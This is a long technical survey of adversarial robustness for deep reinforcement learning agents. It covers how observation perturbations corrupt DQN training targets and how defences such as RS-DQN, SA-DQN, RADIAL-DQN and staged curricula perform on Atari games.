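For example, a Cart-pole agent might be in a state s where the network values pushing left at 50 and pushing right at 48. Each step earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Without an attack, the agent pushes left and reaches a state where the target network values the best action at 50. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, so the update slightly raises the estimate for pushing left.

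Now suppose an attack makes the agent push right, but the replay memory stores only true states. The push leads to a state worth 47, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 47 = 47.53, and the update correctly lowers the estimate for pushing right, which was a bad move. Q-learning can learn from this action because the target assumes the best play from the next state onwards, whatever caused the action. In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fischer, Stalder and colleagues point to theoretical results that Q-learning finds the correct values if the agent explores randomly enough. Guided exploration works this way, and so does Pattanaik and colleagues' retraining loop if its memory holds true states.

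Perturbing the next observation does more damage. Suppose the agent pushes left from a clean frame, but the attacker alters the frame that follows, and the target network values the best action there at 49 instead of 50. The training target falls to 49.51, so the update lowers the estimate for the correct move instead of raising it. This can't happen to a classifier, because altering an image doesn't change its label.

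If the attacker alters only the current frame, the update looks much more like the classifier's. Suppose the network values pushing left at 47 on the altered frame. The target is still 50.5, so the update pulls the altered frame's value up towards the clean frame's. The method in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) starts from this standard recipe, which trains the model normally and then continues training it on perturbed inputs.

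But this update trains the network's estimate for pushing left only if the agent pushed left, whereas a classifier is trained on the correct label whatever it predicts. If the attack succeeded, the agent pushed right, perhaps because the network valued that at 49.6 on the altered frame. Training lowers this estimate towards 47.53, which is still above the 47 for pushing left. The agent will keep making the same mistake on this frame until it tries pushing left or learns from similar frames.

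In the December experiment, each perturbed frame entered the memory twice, as the next observation in one transition and the current observation in the following one. It could therefore corrupt the target in the first transition and help the network learn to cope with it in the second.

### How a small error in the target spreads

The mixed-memory formula describes the error in a single update, but bootstrapping passes that error on to earlier states. Suppose that each perturbed next observation lowers the maximum Q-value by 0.01, and that the attacker perturbs observations with probability p. On average, this lowers the target by 0.99 × 0.01p. The value of the next state has fallen too, because its own target came from a possibly perturbed observation one step later. If D is the total fall along a very long chain of states, then

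D = γ(D + 0.01p), so D = 0.99 × 0.01p / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99p.

The average error per step grows 99-fold. It grows less near the end of an episode, where the last target contains only the reward.

The error also takes time to grow. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, describe DQN training as a sequence of optimisation problems, each with a fixed target network and usually lasting 8,000 updates. If the network solves each problem exactly, the error spreads back one step per problem and reaches 63% of its final size after 100 problems, or 800,000 updates.

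In Behzadan and Hsu's Cart-pole settings, the target network updates every 500 steps, so the same growth takes about 50,000 steps, which is also how long it takes to overwrite their replay memory. They attributed the brief early peak in the scores at p = 0.8 and 1.0 to leftover clean transitions. If the settings above applied to these runs, a slowly spreading target error would fit the timing equally well. Changing how often the target network updates while keeping the memory the same size would have distinguished the two explanations.

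The error is linear in p. At p = 0.8 it is exactly twice as large as at p = 0.4, with no sudden change in between, so it can't explain on its own why agents recovered at one probability and not at the other. It need not affect the agent's behaviour at all. If the attack lowers the values of all actions equally, the best action stays the best. The choice flips only if the values shift unequally and the difference exceeds the gap between them. The table shows both cases for an agent that values pushing left at 10 and pushing right at 9.5:

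| Attack probability p | Fall in value | Both actions fall | Only left falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 9.80 against 9.30, goes left | 9.80 against 9.50, goes left |
| 0.4 | 0.396 | 9.60 against 9.10, goes left | 9.60 against 9.50, goes left |
| 0.8 | 0.792 | 9.21 against 8.71, goes left | 9.21 against 9.50, goes right |
| 1.0 | 0.990 | 9.01 against 8.51, goes left | 9.01 against 9.50, goes right |

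The last column matches the pattern in the experiments, but only because the gap is 0.5. With a gap of 0.1, the choice would flip at a p of about 0.1, and with a gap of 1 it would never flip. Gaps differ from state to state, so play should get gradually worse as p rises. The last column is also an extreme case. A Cart-pole agent can usually correct itself after one different push, so the futures following the two actions soon look alike and most of the drop in value affects both.

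FGSM also does not always lower the maximum. It reduces the preferred action's value relative to the others, which it can do by raising one of the others. For example, changing two values from 3.0 and 2.9 to 2.8 and 3.1 raises the maximum by 0.1, while changing them to 2.7 and 2.8 lowers it by 0.2. Even errors that average zero tend to raise the maximum. If two actions are both worth 3.0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability, the maximum averages 3.05. Another complication is that the attacker computes the perturbation from the current network, while the target network evaluates the frame. None of the early studies measured how far perturbed frames shifted the targets, or in which direction, so the role of this bias in their results is an inference.

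An agent plays worse under attack, so its values should arguably fall. In the equation Zhang and colleagues give for this, the value of the next state under attack depends on the action the agent picks when it sees the altered frame, but that action takes effect in the true state. Suppose that in the true next state pushing left is worth 50 and pushing right is worth 47, but the altered frame makes pushing right look best, at 49.6. The correct next-state value is 50 for the clean game and 47 for the attacked one, but the DQN uses 49.6. This error should shrink as the network learns what happens after it acts on altered frames, but the attacker keeps computing new ones.

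### Experiments that separate the paths

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, come closest to testing these paths separately. They compared a DQN with two distributional methods, which predict how likely different returns are instead of only the average. C51 assigns probabilities to fixed ranges of returns, and QRDQN estimates the quantiles of the return. In the main experiments, they perturbed the current observation throughout training, using three steps of PGD for the adversarial version. The following table shows how much of its unperturbed score each agent kept in Breakout:

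| Agent | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 29.8% | About 0% |
| C51 | 61.0% | 6.3% |
| QRDQN | 107.1% | 132.6% |

The DQN collapsed at a quarter of the perturbation bound that Behzadan and Munir used. Perturbing the current observation can therefore be enough to cause failure, even without corrupted targets. The comparison with the December experiment is loose, though, because these agents had to learn the game from scratch under attack.

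In an appendix, Sun and colleagues report experiments that perturbed the current observation, the next one or both. In Breakout, noise on the next observation harmed the DQN more than noise on the current one. This supports the idea that noise does more harm when it enters through the target, although the Breakout results average only three runs.

Sun and colleagues explain the DQN's weakness by its loss. With a squared error, the gradient with respect to the input features is proportional to the difference between target and estimate, so it has no upper limit. For C51's loss, they prove a limit on the gradient that doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation. This may be part of the reason, but Asadi and colleagues note that DQNs in practice use the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors and so limits the gradient too. If Sun and colleagues' DQN used that loss, unbounded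 gradients can't explain its collapse. They also say that other factors, such as how well the networks represent their inputs, may contribute.

More evidence about the target comes from work on data augmentation, in which researchers randomly transform training images to help an agent generalise. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) reports that transforming both the current and the next observation can greatly increase target variance, which destabilises Q-learning. *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links lower target variance to more stable training, and discusses leaving the transformations out of the target for this reason.

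Variance does not explain the December threshold either, at least in the simple example above. If a fraction p of next observations lowers the maximum by a fixed amount, the added variance is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.24 at p = 0.4, 0.16 at p = 0.8 and zero at p = 1.0, so the added variance was larger for an agent that recovered (p = 0.4) than for those that did not (p = 0.8 and 1.0). Real perturbations change the maximum by varying amounts, which would add some variance even at p = 1.0.

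Fischer and colleagues' results suggest that the changed action matters a great deal. They trained ordinary DQNs under a one-step attack with a bound of 0.004, the same as Behzadan and Munir's, but reversed its sign. The perturbation then strengthened the agent's preference for its current action instead of weakening it. They intended this as a trap, expecting the agent to seem to learn well during training and then do badly once the helpful perturbations stopped. These are the average scores over 15 games, with and without a four-step PGD attack at test time:

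| Game | Clean, normal training | Clean, reversed attack in training | Attacked, normal training | Attacked, reversed attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 21.7 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 220.0 | 3.3 | 45.3 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 20.5 | −20.7 | −12.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 84.8 | −2.8 | 9.2 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 7,067 | 0 | 1,267 |

The DQNs learned all five games, and each withstood the test attack better than its normally trained counterpart. Small perturbations during training evidently need not ruin a DQN when they do not affect its choice of action. However, reversing the sign also changes how the perturbation affects the targets, so the test does not isolate the effect of the action path. Fischer and colleagues' agents also included several later improvements to the DQN.

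The same paper claims that adversarial training directly on the Q-network severely hurts performance, but it doesn't test this and instead cites two studies, one by Behzadan and Munir and the other by Pattanaik and colleagues. Behzadan and Munir's runs at high attack probabilities fit the claim. Pattanaik and colleagues' results do not fit it well, since their retrained agents scored higher than ordinary ones on altered machines.

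### Defending a choice that may be wrong

The usual attack on a DQN uses the network's preferred action in place of a correct label, and so does the training method of Zhang and colleagues. Both rely on the network already playing well.

Pattanaik and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the Q-values are close to optimal. They justify it by noting that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the exact values as training time tends to infinity, but acknowledge that there is no general proof of this for deep networks. The assumption is reasonable for an attack on a finished agent. It becomes less reliable during retraining as the agent's play gets worse, and more of the attacks may push the agent towards better moves. Nobody knows how often this happened in the early experiments, because no one compared the agents' choices with those of a stronger player.

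A Q-learning agent may also have no fixed correct action to defend. Zhang and colleagues construct a game with three states in which the attacker can make one state look like another. The policy that is best without the attack gets no reward under it, because its action is always wrong for the true state. A policy that picks actions at random gets some reward, since misleading it makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues also prove that some attacked games have a random policy that no deterministic policy can match in every state, and that some have no policy that is best in every state. A DQN that always takes the action with the highest Q-value is deterministic, so this could limit it in principle. But it doesn't explain the Atari failures, where a change of one grey level leaves the ball and paddles visible.

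### Old perturbations and moving targets

A DQN also trains on old perturbations from its replay memory, whereas adversarial training of a classifier recomputes perturbations for every batch. When the memory is full and sampled uniformly, the average sampled transition is half as old as the oldest one. Behzadan and Hsu's memory holds 50,000 transitions, so the average one is 25,000 steps old, and the target network has changed 50 times since it was stored.

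Training on a perturbation this old can still help, since many perturbations transfer between similar networks, but the perturbation may no longer be the worst case for the current network. The early studies did not recompute perturbations each time the algorithm drew a batch, which would have shown how much their age matters, so the harm from old perturbations remains an inference.

Asadi and colleagues measured how much a new target network changes the training objective in Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the DQN. They compared the current gradient with the running average of past gradients that the optimiser uses to choose its next step. A similarity of 1 means the two point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Over 12 Atari games, the average similarity fell from 0.389 just before the target network changed to −0.002 just after, so past gradients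 no longer indicated what the network needed to learn next.

The Q-learning objective already changes during training, and adversarial retraining adds an attack that changes with the network's weights. But the changing objective can't be the main cause of the failures, because DQNs learn well despite it when there is no attack. Rainbow did no worse when its target network changed after every update, while the plain DQN needed long intervals between changes.

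### A different set of states

Because a DQN's actions determine its training data, an attack also changes which states the agent learns about. A Cart-pole agent that keeps the pole up for 500 steps per episode fills a replay memory of 50,000 transitions with 100 episodes. If an attack makes it drop the pole after ten steps, the same memory holds 5,000 short episodes, with no examples of keeping the pole up for longer.

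Some of these new states are useful practice, as Pattanaik and colleagues intended, but only if the agent can still recover from them. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes how an unconstrained adversary can destabilise training by repeatedly driving the agent into extreme or unrecoverable states. It also reports that two networks estimating the value of the same action can disagree widely under such perturbations. Its adversary follows Pinto and colleagues' design and disturbs the machine itself, so this is only indirect evidence about false observations.

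Zhang and colleagues' results with another algorithm show that the problem goes beyond Q-learning. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from recent episodes, keeps no replay memory and takes no maximum over Q-values. It therefore avoids both stale perturbations and the DQN's kind of target error, yet training it under attack went even worse than training DDPG, which has a replay memory and bootstrapped Q-value targets. These are the scores without an attack at test time:

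| Task and algorithm | Normal training | Every step attacked in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,168 | 6 |
| Hopper, DDPG | 3,302 | 973 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | −113 |
| Walker2d, DDPG | 1,870 | 462 |

In each task, both algorithms faced the same perturbation bound but different attacks. PPO doesn't learn Q-values, so Zhang and colleagues searched for observations with a low estimated state value, a method they consider poorly suited to observation attacks. Because the attacks differed, the results can't show that a replay memory protects an agent, but they do show that adversarial training can fail without a replay memory or a maximum over Q-values. PPO and DQN both train on data produced by the attacked agent's own behaviour.

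### Mistakes that compound

A single mistake can also keep the agent from reaching the rest of an episode. Suppose a task requires 50 correct decisions in a row, each observation is attacked with probability p, and each attacked observation causes a fatal mistake 5% of the time. The agent then completes (1 − 0.05p)⁵⁰ of its attempts, which is 61% at p = 0.2, 36% at 0.4, 13% at 0.8 and 8% at 1.0.

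This could explain a threshold better than the linear target error can. An agent that rarely succeeds learns little about how to succeed, so it plays worse and succeeds even less often. At a lower attack probability, it may succeed often enough to keep learning. But Behzadan and Munir's data can't confirm this, and the calculation ignores the agent's ability to recover from mistakes, which is considerable in Pong.

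Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, propose a training method to address this problem. Their example is an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can tolerate badly corrupted observations because a wrong step is easy to correct. On the bridge, the same corruption can make crossing nearly impossible, however long the agent trains. An attack of constant size will therefore be too weak in some places or too strong in others.

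Their solution is to limit how much of the achievable return an attack may destroy. Let Q_clean be the best return available after an action without an attack, and Q_worst the best available under the strongest attack allowed. An attack preserves a fraction α of the difference if the best return available under it, Q_attack, satisfies

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 68 must remain achievable. A larger α gives a milder attack.

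The exact values are unknown in a realistic task, so Schott and colleagues estimate them with neural networks, using a slowly updated copy of the agent. At each step of training, the attack works as follows:

1. It computes the direction in which a change to the observation would most reduce the estimated value of the agent's action. The value estimate itself uses the unaltered state, which avoids the error in Pattanaik and colleagues' gradient for DDPG.
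2. It estimates the return without an attack and at the reference size of 0.3, and calculates the threshold from the two.
3. It considers 40 sizes, each three quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that keeps the estimated return above the threshold.
4. It draws the actual size at random from an exponential distribution, with a 99% chance that it does not exceed that limit. The size can never exceed 0.5.

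The method was tested on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The starting agent had already trained for 20 million steps with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for real-valued actions that uses a replay memory. It then trained for another 30 million steps under observation attacks, with three random seeds per setting. The attack sizes limit the length of the whole perturbation, not the change to each input.

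Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 kept strong scores over the whole range of attack sizes, and 0.6 worked best. Agents trained at a constant attack size did well against attacks of that size, but not against much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained with sizes drawn uniformly at random resisted a broader range, but scored lower than the best reward-preserving agent, both with and without an attack. Schott and colleagues report in an appendix that agents trained for a particular attack size sometimes did slightly better at that size.

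The experiment supports varying the strength of the attack, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting that strength to each state. With the exponential distribution in step 4, the average attack is about 22% as large as the limit found in step 3, so the agents trained on many weak attacks and a few strong ones. A uniform distribution gives a different mix, which could account for part of the advantage. Drawing attack sizes from the same exponential distribution regardless of the state would have been a better control.

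It is also a single task, and SAC is not a DQN. The method does deal with one problem with replay memory. When it updates the network that selects attack sizes, it recomputes the size of the next attack instead of reusing the stored size. Schott and colleagues consider this important for consistent targets, but they don't report a version without it.

### Perturbation as data augmentation

Adversarial retraining may still work despite these problems. Behzadan and Hsu argue that perturbed frames act as augmented data. The network trains on several versions of the same situation, which makes it less likely to rely on details that an attacker can easily change. This assumes that a perturbed frame calls for the same move as the original, which is true for small perturbations in Atari, such as a change of one grey level.

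The recoveries at p = 0.2 and 0.4 fit this view, since the agents became more robust even though the perturbations affected their actions, targets and current observations. At these probabilities, most observations were still clean, so the agents kept practising ordinary play and had chances to correct their mistakes.

Sun and colleagues found that mild noise could improve ordinary learning. With random noise of standard deviation 0.01 during training, C51 scored 146.5% of its noise-free result in Breakout. They suggest that the noise helped it explore and generalise. But the plain DQN kept only 59.1% of its score under the same noise, so the benefit evidently depends on the algorithm. Three runs are also few for a game with such variable scores.

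*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning* offers a reason why augmentation helps classifiers more reliably than reinforcement learning agents. Researchers introduced augmentation to stop large networks from overfitting to a fixed data set, but a reinforcement learning agent often has trouble learning even its training environment, and extra variation makes that harder. Groups that began with an agent that already played well got better results, which fits this explanation.

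If the augmentation argument is right, perturbing only the current observation should keep most of the benefit and avoid the errors in the target. The early experiments never tested this change separately, but from late 2019 several groups designed training methods that kept perturbed frames out of the target.

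## From late 2019: keeping attacks out of the value target

The training methods that followed the early experiments compute the DQN's target from clean frames and attack only the current frame. They also train the network to choose the same action on the attacked frame as on the clean one. This makes the task much more like image classification, with the action chosen on the clean frame serving as the correct label.

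### A student that plays the game

In November 2019, Fischer and colleagues split the DQN's work between two networks of the same design. One is an ordinary Q-network. The other, the student, learns to imitate the Q-network's choices on attacked frames. The student also plays the game, both during training and at test time. They call the combination RS-DQN, for Robust Student-DQN. Each training step runs as follows:

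1. The student chooses an action, and the replay memory stores the transition.
2. The Q-network trains on a batch from the memory with the usual DQN loss.
3. For each frame s, an attack on the student finds a perturbed frame s_d that makes the student's own preferred action less likely.
4. The student trains to choose, on s_d, the action that the Q-network prefers on s.

The loss in the last step is

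L = −log p(a_Q | s_d), where a_Q is the action with the highest Q(s, a)

and p is the softmax of the student's outputs. If the Q-network values pushing left at 50 and pushing right at 48 on the clean frame, the label is "left". A student that gives "left" a probability of 30% on the attacked frame has a loss of 1.20, which drops to 0.11 once the probability reaches 90%.

The label does not depend on which move the agent made, so the student learns the preferred move from every frame in the batch, including those where the agent made a different one.

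The networks split each Q-value into a value for the state and an advantage for each action. In the experiments, the loss had a second term that penalized differences between the student's state value on the attacked frame and the Q-network's state value on the clean frame.

Researchers had already used this kind of imitation, called policy distillation, to copy a finished DQN into a smaller network. In Fischer and colleagues' method, the student network instead learns alongside the Q-network and gathers the data for both. Because the student lags behind the Q-network, they gave it extra noise for exploration. They stress that imitation does not protect the student unless it trains on attacked frames.

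### Scores on five Atari games

Fischer and colleagues trained each agent for 4 million frames and kept the weights that scored highest in validation games. The perturbation bound was 0.004, and the attack used to train the student took a single step, like FGSM. These are average scores over 15 games, with and without a four-step PGD attack:

| Game | Clean, DQN | Clean, RS-DQN | Attacked, DQN | Attacked, RS-DQN |
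|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 29.33 | 0.00 | 27.93 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 112.66 | 3.33 | 121.33 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 16.73 | −20.73 | 15.87 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 93.27 | −2.80 | 70.33 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 11,920 | 0 | 9,293 |

The four-step attack made the DQN lose almost every point in Pong but lowered RS-DQN's average score by less than one point. RS-DQN's student network had trained only on single-step perturbations, so its resistance to this attack is better evidence of robustness than the results of Kos and Song, who used FGSM for both retraining and testing.

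Fischer and colleagues describe RS-DQN's clean scores as only slightly lower than the DQN's. That is fair for Boxing, but the score on Bank Heist fell by half. The Bank Heist scores are very noisy, with standard deviations of 239 for the DQN and 165 for RS-DQN, because an agent usually did well on one level and then scored almost nothing on the next. With 15 games each, the difference of 109 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. The smaller losses on Pong and Freeway are statistically much clearer, but they are still differences between particular trained agents, and Fischer and colleagues do not mention repeating the training.

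The tables also don't show whether the defense needs two networks, because they include no Q-network adversarially trained on its own. The DQNs trained under the reversed attack can't serve as this baseline, since that attack was not a defense. The tables omit a student trained only on clean frames, which would have shown how much of the resistance came from the attacked frames.

### Guaranteed choices

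Even if a PGD attack fails to change an action, another perturbation might succeed. For a second version of RS-DQN, Fischer and colleagues used DiffAI, a method that replaces each pixel with the interval of values it could take and calculates the resulting interval at every layer.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier, with the score z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃, shows the idea. Changing each pixel by up to ε changes the score by up to 9ε. The clean score was 0.6, so at ε = 0.05 the perturbed score must lie between 0.15 and 1.05. It stays positive, so no perturbation of that size can change the choice. At ε = 0.1 the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.5, which includes negative scores, so it no longer guarantees that the choice stays the same. In a deep network the calculated intervals are often much wider than the range of values the network can actually reach, so a network may be robust even when the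 method can't prove it.

The student started with ordinary imitation. Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, the weight in the loss shifted to the interval calculation and ε rose from 0 to 1/255. The last column shows the average size of perturbation, in grey levels, for which the calculation could guarantee the student's action:

| Game | DQN score | Student's score | Guaranteed size |
|---|---|---|---|
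| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

For the ordinary DQN, the guaranteed size was at most 0.001 grey levels. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the student provably keeps its action when every pixel changes by one level. But the guaranteed sizes are averages, so individual frames could fall below one level even if the average is just above it. An action that is guaranteed not to change can also be a bad one, as the Pong score shows.

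### When no policy is best

Zhang and colleagues began their 2020 paper by modeling the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker may show the agent any observation from a permitted set B(s), such as all frames within ε of the real one.

For a fixed policy π, the lowest expected return that an attacker can force from s satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) E[ r + γV(s′) ], where the sum runs over all actions a.

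Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to the right values. The attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which its actions are the observations it can show the agent and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The agent's problem is harder because every change to its policy changes which attack is worst.

Their three-state game shows how hard it can be. In each state the agent can stay or move on to the next state in a loop. It earns one point for leaving state 1 and one point for each step it stays in state 2 or 3. The attacker can make any state look like any other. (The published list of transitions contradicts the rewards, but the published values fit this version.) With γ = 0.99, these are the values under the worst attack:

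| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is worth 100 from every state. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker shows it state 2 when the agent is in state 1, and state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3.

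No policy is best in every state, at least among stationary policies, which apply the same rule to the current observation at every step. A policy that was best everywhere would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, so it would always have to stay when it saw either of them. It would also have to earn something from state 1, so it would sometimes have to move when it saw that state. But the attacker could then show it state 1 while it was in state 2, and it would sometimes move and lose a point.

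Memory removes the problem in this game if the agent can see its rewards and the attacker can't falsify them. The agent stays for one step, and if it earns nothing, it must be in state 1, so it moves once and then stays for good. This strategy is worth 99 from state 1 and 100 from the other two, whatever the attacker shows. Zhang and colleagues followed up on the idea of memory in 2021 and found that a policy with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could be more robust in simulated control tasks.

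The 2021 paper also separates two weaknesses. A policy may be fragile even when the agent reads its observations perfectly, or the network may extract the wrong features from a frame that still shows everything. Zhang and colleagues think the second is probably the main weakness in Atari games. If they are right, a DQN mostly needs a network whose choices stay the same when the frame changes slightly.

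### The SA-DQN penalty

The 2020 paper supports this aim with a theorem. The most an attack can cost a policy is α times the largest shift in action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause, where 0 means no shift and 1 a complete one. The constant is

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest reward.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, although no policy can lose more than 100 points of return. A DQN always takes its highest-valued action, so the shift in any state is either 0 or 1. If an attack can change the action in even one state, the limit is therefore 19,802, which is too high to be informative. The theorem supports keeping actions the same under attack, but it is of little use for judging an agent that does this in most states and fails in a few.

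SA-DQN, the method Zhang and colleagues derived from this idea, adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss. For a state s with preferred action a*, the penalty is

max{ max [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where the inner maximum covers every permitted observation ŝ and every action a other than a*. If pushing left is the preferred action, and the worst perturbation makes the network value left at 47 and right at 49.6, the penalty is 2.6. Training then raises the value of left on that frame and lowers the value of right. Once left leads by more than the small margin c, the penalty stops changing and has no further effect.

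During training, the agent acts on clean frames and stores them in memory, and the target uses the clean next frame. Of the three ways an attack can affect a DQN's training, only perturbing the current observation remains, and the perturbed observation enters through a separate term.

Attacks still have some influence on the target in SA-DQN, because it uses one network where RS-DQN uses two. Suppose the true values of left and right are 50 and 49.9, and c is 1. The DQN loss pushes the gap between them towards 0.1, while the penalty pushes it to at least 1, even on the worst perturbed frame. If the network ends up overestimating left, the target network copies the error. In RS-DQN, the attacked frames change only the student's weights. Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty's weight small, between 0.005 and 0.02, which should limit this effect.

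They also trained the network without the penalty for the first 1.5 million frames, then raised ε from 0 to 1/255 over the next 4 million and held it there for the last half million. The network therefore had time to learn to prefer sensible actions before the penalty began to protect those preferences against perturbations.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the penalty in two ways. PGD searches for a bad perturbation but may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation, which is related to the interval method but gives tighter bounds, calculates an upper limit on the penalty that no perturbation can exceed. Training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 for SA-DQN with PGD and 50 for SA-DQN with convex relaxation.

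### A DQN trained directly on attacked frames

Zhang and colleagues compared SA-DQN with the baseline mentioned earlier, a DQN trained with half of its frames under attack. Each cell gives the average clean score over 50 games, then the score under ten-step PGD with a bound of 1/255:

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 1,308 / 56 |
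| Half of frames attacked in training | 10.1 / −21.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 1,126 / 9 |
| SA-DQN, PGD | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 1,245 / 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, convex relaxation | 21.0 / 21.0 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

The directly trained DQN scored lower on clean frames and gained no protection against attacks. The same was true on RoadRunner, where it averaged 22,944 on clean frames and 14 under attack. SA-DQN with convex relaxation scored about 44,700 there with or without an attack.

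This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the early method fails for DQNs, but the paper describes the baseline in little detail. Zhang and colleagues describe the attack during training only by giving the share of frames attacked and citing Behzadan and Munir's December paper. They do not specify the size of the perturbations, or whether the attack began after the agent had learned to play. If it ran from the start, the agent was never retrained in the December paper's sense. Zhang and colleagues also trained all their Atari agents for 6 million frames and showed them one frame at a time instead of four.

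Behzadan and Munir's agents had gained some resistance to FGSM, but Zhang and colleagues report no FGSM test, so it is unclear whether their agents did too. Zhang and colleagues trained their simulated control agents many times because results varied so much between runs, but they don't report doing the same for Atari.

The same table includes RS-DQN, which scored 239 on BankHeist without an attack and 191 with one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SA-DQN does better in most games, but the comparison also reflects the quality of the underlying agents. Fischer and colleagues' ordinary DQN scored 222 on BankHeist, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 1,308, so most of the difference in clean scores existed before either defense was added. The RS-DQN agents had also trained under the reversed attack and were tested with four steps of PGD instead of ten.

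Convex relaxation also let Zhang and colleagues prove, for every frame of their Pong and Freeway games, that no permitted perturbation would change SA-DQN's action. They could prove the same for 98.4% of frames in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. They could not prove it for any frame with the version trained with PGD, even in Pong, where that version won every point under attack. The Pong proofs cover only the games they played, not every possible starting position.

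### The clean target in RADIAL-DQN

In 2021, Oikarinen and colleagues proposed RADIAL-DQN, which puts interval bounds inside the squared error of the DQN loss. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* sets out the first of its two versions. The total loss is

L = w L_standard + (1 − w) L_adv,

where w sets the balance between the ordinary DQN loss and an adversarial one. For a transition in which the agent took action a, the adversarial loss is

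L_adv = (y − Q̃(s, a))² + Σ (Q(s, b) − Q̃(s, b))², with y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻).

The sum covers every action b that the agent did not take. Q̃ is the upper or lower end of the range of values an action can have when the current frame changes by up to ε. The next frame s′ appears only in y, and the target network receives it unperturbed.

Suppose the agent pushed left and the target is 50.5. On the clean frame, the network's values are 50 for left and 48 for right. Under perturbation, left could fall between 47 and 52, and right between 46 and 49.6. For left, the end further from the target is 47, so the squared error is 3.5² = 12.25. For right, the end further from the clean value is 46, so the squared error is 2² = 4. The adversarial loss is therefore 16.25, and the ordinary loss is 0.5² = 0.25. With w = 0.8 as the weight on the ordinary loss, the total is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 16.25 =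 3.45.

Like RS-DQN's labels, the second term deals with the lack of rewards for actions the agent did not take. The agent did not push right, so there is no reward from which to learn that action's value, but the action's clean value can still serve as the label for its value under attack.

The second version, which worked better in practice, instead penalises overlap between the actions' intervals. In the example they overlap from 47 to 49.6, so the bounds don't exclude a perturbation that puts right ahead of left. But interval bounds quickly become too wide to be useful as ε grows, which limits both versions to small perturbations. A 30-step PGD attack at 5/255 reduced RADIAL-DQN's average in Pong to −17.7.

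### Raising the bound in stages

The 2022 curriculum method starts from a RADIAL-DQN agent that already withstands perturbations of 3/255 and raises the bound in steps of 1/255. Each stage works as follows:

1. Take the best agent so far and retrain it at the next bound for 4.5 million frames.
2. Repeat this from the same starting agent, up to a fixed number of runs.
3. Give each new agent a mark, equal to its clean score plus the average of its attacked scores at the current and previous bounds.
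4. Keep the agent with the highest mark for the next stage.

One variant skips any perturbation bound that the agent already withstands. The agent's overall score includes its performance without an attack, because agents that played well without one were also more stable in later stages.

The main version replaces the interval bounds with actual attacks, which remain useful at larger ε. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

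Σ p(a | s + δ) Q(s, a; θ⁻), where the sum runs over all actions a.

Here p is the softmax of the current network's values on the attacked frame, and the target network evaluates each action in the true state. Pattanaik and colleagues had used the target network to check their candidate perturbations in much the same way. To save time, the attack takes a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

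The replay memory stores the perturbation δ beside the clean transition, so training can add δ to the current frame without altering the next one. The memory holds 50,000 transitions instead of RADIAL-DQN's 200,000, so new perturbations replace old ones sooner.

These are average scores under attack, each the lowest from several attack methods:

| Agent | Pong, 20/255 | Freeway, 15/255 | BankHeist, 10/255 |
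|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | 19.3 | 63.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | −21.0 | 13.4 | 0.0 |
| Retraining at one bound | −0.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Stages, one run each | −21.0 | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Stages, best of several runs | 21.0 | 21.6 | 988.5 |
| Same, with skipping | 20.9 | 25.9 | 664.0 |

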